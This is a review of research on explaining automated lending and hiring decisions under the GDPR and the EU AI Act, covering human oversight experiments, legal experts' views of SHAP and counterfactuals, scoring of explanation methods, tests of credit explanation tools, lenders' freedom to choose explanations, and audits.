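The AI Act relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination, but staff seem poor at noticing it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The professionals followed both equally often, in about 55% of cases. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. The experiment compared two kinds of advice, so it does not measure the effect of adding an explanation.

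The evidence on hiring is similar. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI models that preferred candidates of a particular race. People's choices tended to reflect the AI's bias (HRD, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). The bias in their choices fell by 13% when they first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations.

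An explanation could instead warn reviewers about bias directly. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, with 48 non-experts who decided whether to grant parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers had altered the criminal records so that the same histories appeared equally often for each sex and ethnic group.

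People made significantly less biased decisions by sex and ethnicity with the charts than when they decided alone. Much of this improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced. The paper's abstract describes the additional gain from the charts as marginal, and the charts did not make people less inclined to follow the AI. The bias figures in the charts came from a random number generator, so participants could learn nothing true about any model from them. If the charts helped, they probably did so by reminding people to think about bias, which a lender could do without explaining its model.

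### What legal experts made of four explanations

Lawyers ask instead whether an explanation lets the person use her rights. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) put this question to experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. They contacted about thirty, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

In the questionnaire, the experts played the part of a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank had refused loans to two customers, one whom its model had correctly rated as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly rated that way. The model consisted of many decision trees trained on German loan records from the 1970s, and was right in 81.5% of cases. Each expert received general information about the model, a global explanation and two of three local ones:

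| Explanation | What the experts saw | What they found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | A chart of each feature's average contribution across customers | Anything about the customer's own case |
| Local SHAP | Two charts of how the customer's features moved the score away from the average | A readable format and more detail on single features |
| Counterfactuals | A table with the customer's data beside two altered versions that the model would accept | An account of how the bank chose these versions, and changes the customer could make |
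| Rules | One rule that led to the refusal and one that would have led to acceptance | Plain language, and the effect of any other change |

The materials help to explain the complaints. One customer had no current account and at most two dependants. In the first counterfactual, this customer had an overdrawn account and at least three dependants. Following it as advice would mean opening an account, overdrawing it and supporting more people. The rule for refusal began "IF checking_account <= 0.16", which would mean nothing to most customers.

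The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One described the local SHAP charts as "too difficult for me". The global chart did worst, and the experts did not think a customer could use it to contest a decision. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would be good enough for that purpose, while opinion on local SHAP was evenly divided. The experts considered both counterfactuals and local SHAP inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought the counterfactuals would please a customer by showing her how to improve her creditworthiness, but would not help her assess the risk of discrimination. Another pointed out that the customer could at least check whether the bank had entered her data correctly.

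The experts gave much the same answers for the customer who was rightly refused and the one who was wrongly refused, so the researchers combined the answers. The experts could not say that any of the four explanations complied with the GDPR. They thought compliance depended largely on whether the explanation allowed people to exercise their rights.

The experts asked for plain text alongside the charts, the weight of each factor in the customer's own case, the threshold for a high-risk rating, and information about the training data. Most preferred local explanations in the questionnaire, but two interviewees also wanted a global one. One suggested layered explanations that let readers click for more detail. Others mentioned translations and versions for people with disabilities. Like Górski, two argued strongly that the bank should justify the decision as well as explain how the model reached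 it. One lawyer cared more about an efficient procedure for challenging a decision than about whether people understand the rules.

They also disagreed about the bank's interests. In the questionnaire, the experts saw no conflict between explaining a decision and protecting the bank's rights, but some interviewees expected conflicts "in many dimensions". They warned, for example, that outsiders could use explanations to reconstruct the model.

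With so few participants, these opinions can show what lawyers may object to, but not how common each objection is. Most of the experts were academics from the researchers' network, and the researchers acknowledge that some questions were leading. They also told the experts to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, which an applicant's lawyer could not do. The study was designed before the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so the experts were working with less settled law.

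### From the laboratory to a refused loan

The findings on misreading probably apply to real applicants, since Xuan and colleagues tested lay people on a credit decision. A real applicant has more reason to read carefully, but also more reason to look for advice that the explanation does not contain. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether she would spot a wrong decision, because the participants judged other people's files and could not have known that a recorded late payment never happened. An applicant knows her own history and may see such an error at once if the explanation mentions it.

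The employee who reviews her case does not have this knowledge. If the late payment is a bank's error, SHAP will still give it −35 points, and the employee may take that number as support for the refusal. Average accuracy also matters less to the applicant than what happens when the model is wrong, and explanations did the most harm in such cases in the loan and medical student experiments. Professional reviewers may do better than those participants, as the clinicians did in the skin disease study, but the bankers followed fair and discriminatory advice alike, which suggests that professional experience is not always enough.

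A lender could test whether explanations help its staff by planting known errors in a sample of files and counting how many the staff catch with and without explanations. Regulators could ask for the results. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, by Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, describes a ten-week exercise in which a policy student and a computer science student drafted rules on explanations, then tried each week to comply with them or get around them. The team came to see studies with human participants as important evidence that a developer has complied. A study of refusal letters could give people a file containing one false entry and record how many find it.

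## Why does no single approach satisfy all the rules?

Suppose a lender runs this test on its refusal letters and finds that most people spot the false entry. The lender must still give the authorities documentation of its whole system, which a letter about one applicant cannot provide. Each approach to explanation meets some of the law's five demands better than others.

### The four approaches against the five demands

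| Legal demand | Interpretable model | Global explanation | Decision-specific explanation | Task-specific technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure applied | Yes. The formula is the procedure, though the lender must put it in plain words | Partly. It describes the model's usual behaviour, not how the model treated her data | Partly. It accounts for her result but not for the general rule | Rarely. A heat map marks a place, not a procedure |
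| Principal reasons | Yes. Her largest deductions are the reasons, if the lender reports combinations openly | No. An average over all applicants may not match her case | Partly. It ranks reasons, but the order depends on the method and baseline | Partly. A named concept can serve as a reason, but a group of pixels cannot |
| System's role | Partly. It shows what the score counted, not what staff did with the score | No. It covers neither her decision nor the office procedure | Partly. It shows what lowered the score, not how much the score mattered | Partly. It shows what one check, such as a payslip scan, responded to |
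| Documentation | Partly. It gives the whole rule but not the rationale, training data or test results | Partly. It summarises behaviour and has the same gaps | No. A few single cases do not describe a system | Partly. It can expose faults, but only in one kind of data |
| Grounds to contest | Partly. She can check every entry the model used, but it omits facts the model never received | Rarely. It can support a complaint of discrimination but cannot show that her own refusal was wrong | Partly. A counterfactual can lead her to a false entry, if the lender picks the right one | Rarely. She can dispute a named concept but hardly a coloured patch |

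No approach fully meets the last three demands, largely because they concern facts outside the model, which analyzing its formula won't reveal. The demands also conflict, since a letter to an applicant has to be short while technical documentation has to be detailed.

The same difficulty appears in other areas of law. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from fiduciary duties (the duties of people who manage others' affairs), the GDPR, and the rules on product safety and liability. It concluded that each field of law requires different properties and that current methods do not fully meet the requirements of any of them, mainly because they fall short on correctness and confidence estimates. For example, an attribution of −35 points for a late payment usually comes with no estimate of how far off it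 might be.

### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure how well explanation methods fit articles of the AI Act. They drew on 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and focused on methods cited by at least ten surveys. The ten they scored include SHAP, LIME, Anchors, partial dependence and surrogate trees. They also include RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to make extracted rules more faithful, and DiCE, which searches for several varied counterfactuals. The study left out interpretable models that make the decisions directly, so its scores cannot show whether a lender needs a post hoc method.

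They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A lawyer among them worked out which properties each article requires. In this reading, Article 86 calls for short explanations of single decisions, while Article 11 calls for detailed descriptions of the whole system. A mandatory property has a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For each group,

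group score = Σ (λ × rating / 5) / Σ λ

and the overall score is the average of the groups that the article requires. A method gets zero if it explains the wrong thing, for instance only single decisions where the article requires a description of the whole system.

For Article 86, SHAP has two ratings of 5 for faithfulness, which give a group score of 1. Its ratings of 4 for stability and for resistance to manipulation give 0.8 for robustness, and its 3 for brevity gives 0.6. The average is 0.8. SHAP came first for every article:

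| Provision of the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 (explanations to affected people) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 (information for deployers, human oversight) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence, 0.70 |

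ChatGPT made the first estimates of the ratings. The researchers then checked them against the literature and settled disagreements by rereading it together. They changed every one of ChatGPT's ratings, although its estimates may still have influenced the final numbers. No outside experts rated the methods independently, so it is unclear how far specialists would agree.

To test the results, the researchers raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the rankings did not change. They did not vary the ratings, which can affect the rankings more. If they had given SHAP a 3 for stability instead of a 4, its score for Article 11 would have been 0.72 and RuleSHAP would have come first. With the same change, SHAP would still have come first for Article 86. But by the published ratings and formula, DiCE and a related method, CEM, tie with RuleSHAP for third place for that article, at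 0.67.

Averaging also lets a high rating on one criterion make up for a failure on another. Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory under Article 86, but Anchors got the lowest possible rating for it and still came second because its rules are so short. SHAP's stability rating assumes a fixed model and input, and does not reflect how a new baseline can change the main reason for a refusal. The researchers warn that the scores do not prove compliance. The scores are more useful as a shortlist, with reasons that a provider's lawyers and engineers can dispute one by one.

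### Whether lending tools find the features that matter

Tests of the tools give firmer evidence than ratings. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, ran such tests with Blattner and Spiess, two of the economists who developed the theory of targeted explanations. They built four models for approving credit cards, ranging from a logistic regression with more than 40 features to a neural network with several hundred. They then applied tools from seven companies and open-source tools such as SHAP and LIME. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation helped fund the published overview, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023).

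Because nobody had a complete explanation of the complex models to compare the tools with, the researchers changed the features that a tool had identified as reasons for a refusal and measured how far the prediction moved. They compared this with the effect of changing random features, or features closely correlated with the identified ones. Changing the features identified by the best tools moved the prediction more than changing the others did, while changing those identified by the worst tools moved it less, and sometimes in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on the complex models, for which lenders need the tools most.

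No tool was best for every regulatory task. Many tools based on SHAP did well, but some did not, possibly because they implemented SHAP and sampled the data differently. The better tools also tended to identify more of the same features. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers counted payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as one reason, "delinquency".

Some tools do find features that strongly affect a refusal, but the test cannot prove that these are the true reasons. In the toy case, removing the applicant's late payment and high card use raises her score by 60 points. Removing her late payment and short time in the job also raises it by 60, because the extra deduction disappears with the late payment. A tool that wrongly named her short time in the job as the second reason would do equally well on this test. FinRegLab acknowledges that existing tools cannot directly identify such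 interactions inside a complex model.

More surprisingly, some tools could identify features that contributed a good deal to a gap in approvals between groups, but knowing these features did little to close the gap. Companies recommended changes to make the models fairer, and two of the recommendations were to drop the features most closely related to the disparities. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) reports that following these two recommendations did not significantly improve fairness and made predictions much less accurate. One likely reason is that other features carry similar information. If the lender in the toy case stopped using time in the job because it disadvantaged young people, a retrained model might rely on length of credit history, which also tends to be short for them.

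Automated searches worked better. One method trained the model to minimise

prediction error + λ × disparity between groups

Raising λ gives more weight to equality, so a lender can train a series of models and choose among them. The searches also worked on data with a different mix of applicants. They covered many features at once and did not require anyone to explain first why the original model disadvantaged a group. The obstacle was that some of the methods use data on protected traits during training, and in 2023 some lenders feared that this would itself count as illegal discrimination.

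### The party that explains also chooses the explanation

A lender may have reasons to prefer a bad explanation tool even if good ones exist. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) compare a bank that refuses a customer a loan with a company that develops a skin cancer system together with doctors. The company and the doctors both gain if an explanation exposes a fault. The bank loses if the customer uses the explanation to prove discrimination, so it has no incentive to reveal a fault. The bank may also have less trust to lose by giving a false explanation than an expert whom people consult for years, because a refused applicant may never deal with it again.

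The bank can influence the explanation without lying, because it chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the comparison data. Using a common type of black-box model on German credit records, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a model made of many decision trees agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations for the two models even for a case where they agreed.

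The toy lender has the same freedom. Suppose it swaps two deductions, taking off 10 points for a late payment and 20 for high card use:

score = 100 − 10L − 20C − 30(L × C) − 10J

The new formula makes the same decision as the old one for all eight kinds of applicant, and the refused applicant still scores 30. But compared with someone who has no marks, her Shapley values are now −25 for the late payment and −35 for card use, instead of −35 and −25. The lender has changed the main reason for her refusal without changing anyone's result. A lender that doesn't want to draw attention to its records of late payments can adopt the second formula, and nobody could object on the basis of its decisions. Other researchers have shown that a provider can also deliberately make explanations hide what a model uses.

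Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated black box generally has no single true reason for a decision, and that nobody can call one reasonable explanation more correct than another. This goes a little too far, because under both formulas the late payment and the high card use together guarantee a refusal, and neither does so alone. That depends on the decisions, not on how the lender distributes the points. A law that required the lender to give such a combination would leave it less room to choose an explanation, though finding the combinations in a model with hundreds of features can be very hard. FinRegLab's results also show that tests can at least rule out bad tools, and Bordt and colleagues accept this.

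### Access, disclosure and proof

An applicant cannot check the lender's choices from her letter, so someone else must be able to check them. Bordt and colleagues consider two levels of access for an outside examiner. At the lower level, the examiner can submit any file and receive the decision and the explanation, but cannot see the code or the training data. This access lets her check whether an explanation is consistent with the model. It also lets her test the model for discrimination directly, with people and measures she chooses, which is why the researchers write that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless."

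In the toy case, the examiner could work out the whole formula from a few queries, without any letters. With a real model, there are too many possible files to try them all, so she has to choose which ones to test. An explanation can suggest where to start, even if she does not trust it. She also needs some assurance that the lender has given her the model it actually uses. For instance, she could run past applications through it and compare the results with the original decisions. Bordt and colleagues leave open which legal questions an examiner could answer from queries alone.

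With full access, the examiner also sees the code and the data. She can detect a manipulated explanation and retrain the model with other settings, but she will find it much harder to object to a choice that works well. If she discovered that the toy lender had swapped its two deductions, she could show that the swap changed the reasons on its letters, but she could not prove that the first formula was right. Fixing the baseline in advance would not prevent such a swap, but a regulator could require lenders to record why they replaced a model.

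Trade secrets need not prevent either kind of access, because a company can disclose them only to a court or authority, as in the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Someone independent can then read the formula without competitors seeing it. But the judge may need an expert to interpret it, and each case covers only one decision. A supervisor who inspects the model once can protect many applicants at lower cost.

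Cryptography makes it possible to check an explanation without seeing the model. The lender first publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from its formula. It could not later find a different formula that gives the same code. With each refusal it sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, data that lets anyone verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. The proof in the applicant's letter could show that the committed formula gives her file 30 points, and that −35, −25 and −10 are the Shapley values for the stated baseline. A consumer group could run the checking software for her. If all refused applicants received proofs tied to the same commitment, the lender could not secretly use a different formula for some of them.

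The proof would cover only the calculation. It would still be valid if the late payment were a bank's error, or if the lender had chosen a baseline that favored it. For a method such as LIME, which generates randomly altered copies of a file, the rules would also have to fix the random numbers in advance. Otherwise the lender could repeat the run until it liked the result, then prove that result correct. Such proofs also take far more computing than the calculation itself, which matters much more for a large neural network than for a short formula.

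### Allowing only interpretable models for serious decisions

A ban on black boxes is the most radical policy proposal that researchers have drawn from these problems. Bordt and colleagues reason that legislators who are unwilling to leave the deployer any discretion must forbid black boxes and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained models. The applicant would then no longer depend on a separate explanation method that her opponent had chosen. The loss of accuracy would be small in consumer credit, where additive models are almost as accurate as the best black boxes.

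The case is weaker where the accuracy gap is larger, or where the inputs are photographs or free text. A ban might also harm some of the people it is meant to protect. In the lending study, Blattner, Stark and colleagues found that the more complex models were generally more accurate than the simpler ones and had smaller disparities between groups. But their simple model was a logistic regression, which is a weaker baseline than an additive model.

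A ban on black boxes would still leave some discretion, since both versions of the toy formula are readable but give different main reasons. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to exploit, but knew of no research that had tested them between parties with opposing interests. A ban limited to decisions based on data in tables, with an exception for providers who can demonstrate a substantial gain from a black box, would avoid the worst of the accuracy problem, but regulators would have to decide what counts as substantial.

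### A different explanation for each audience

A milder proposal is to combine the approaches. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that providers keep SHAP or RuleSHAP results in the technical file as evidence and give readers simpler rules or trees drawn from them. The toy lender might give its supervisor the formula and test results, its staff the points for each case, and the applicant the main reasons for the decision with one or two counterfactuals. This matches the table of approaches and demands, and it fits FinRegLab's finding that different tasks need different tools.

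Combining approaches lets the lender choose which explanation to give to whom. It could tell its supervisor that late payments matter most and tell most refused applicants about their card use, and both statements could be true. The experiments with credit applicants also showed that people who receive several explanations tend to pick a favourite or assume that all of them agree. Combining approaches therefore works only if all the explanations describe the same version of the model and one authority can compare them. For a small lender, producing and maintaining them might cost more than switching to a readable model.

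Longer notices are not always better either. FinRegLab describes a model that treats late mortgage payments as a much worse sign when the mortgage is large. A notice that mentioned this combination would be more accurate than one that mentioned only the late payments. But the borrower might conclude that she should pay down her mortgage first, and fall behind on other loans. The notice would have to warn her against that conclusion.

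### Requiring a justification

The largest gap in the table is that none of the four approaches gives reasons for the rule itself. Górski's proposal that lenders justify their refusals would fill that gap. Bordt and colleagues also find broad agreement that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable, even where scholars dispute whether it requires an explanation of the algorithm.

But the lender would write the justification, so the problem of incentives would remain. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when a firm formally complies with transparency rules but the consumer learns nothing useful. A bank could do the same with justifications by pasting a standard paragraph about responsible lending into every letter. A duty to justify decisions would be more valuable if the bank also had to state which facts lowered the score, and if a supervisor checked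 a sample of those statements against the model.

### Testing decisions more than explaining them

Bordt and colleagues would have examiners test the provider's decisions and ignore its explanations. The fairness results from the lending study support this approach, because searching for a better model worked and removing the features that tools had identified as the cause did not. Blattner, Stark and colleagues also mention discrimination stress testing, in which a regulator runs a model on hypothetical groups of applicants before the lender uses it. This works for models of any complexity.

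Auditors can also study decisions that a company has already made. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used a large American online lending platform's own loan-level records to audit about 80,000 personal loans for signs of discrimination. An outsider without the company's cooperation would need a legal power to demand such data.

Audits find only the problems the auditor thought to test for, and their quality depends on the regulator's budget and staff. They also describe groups, while the GDPR and the American credit rules give rights to individuals. The argument that explanations are redundant applies to an examiner who can query the model, but an applicant normally cannot.

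An audit of 80,000 loans also would not reveal that a bank had mistakenly recorded one woman's payment as late. The model would have treated her file like any other with a late payment, so the refusal of her loan would look correct in every statistic. She would still need a letter that mentions the late payment to find the error.
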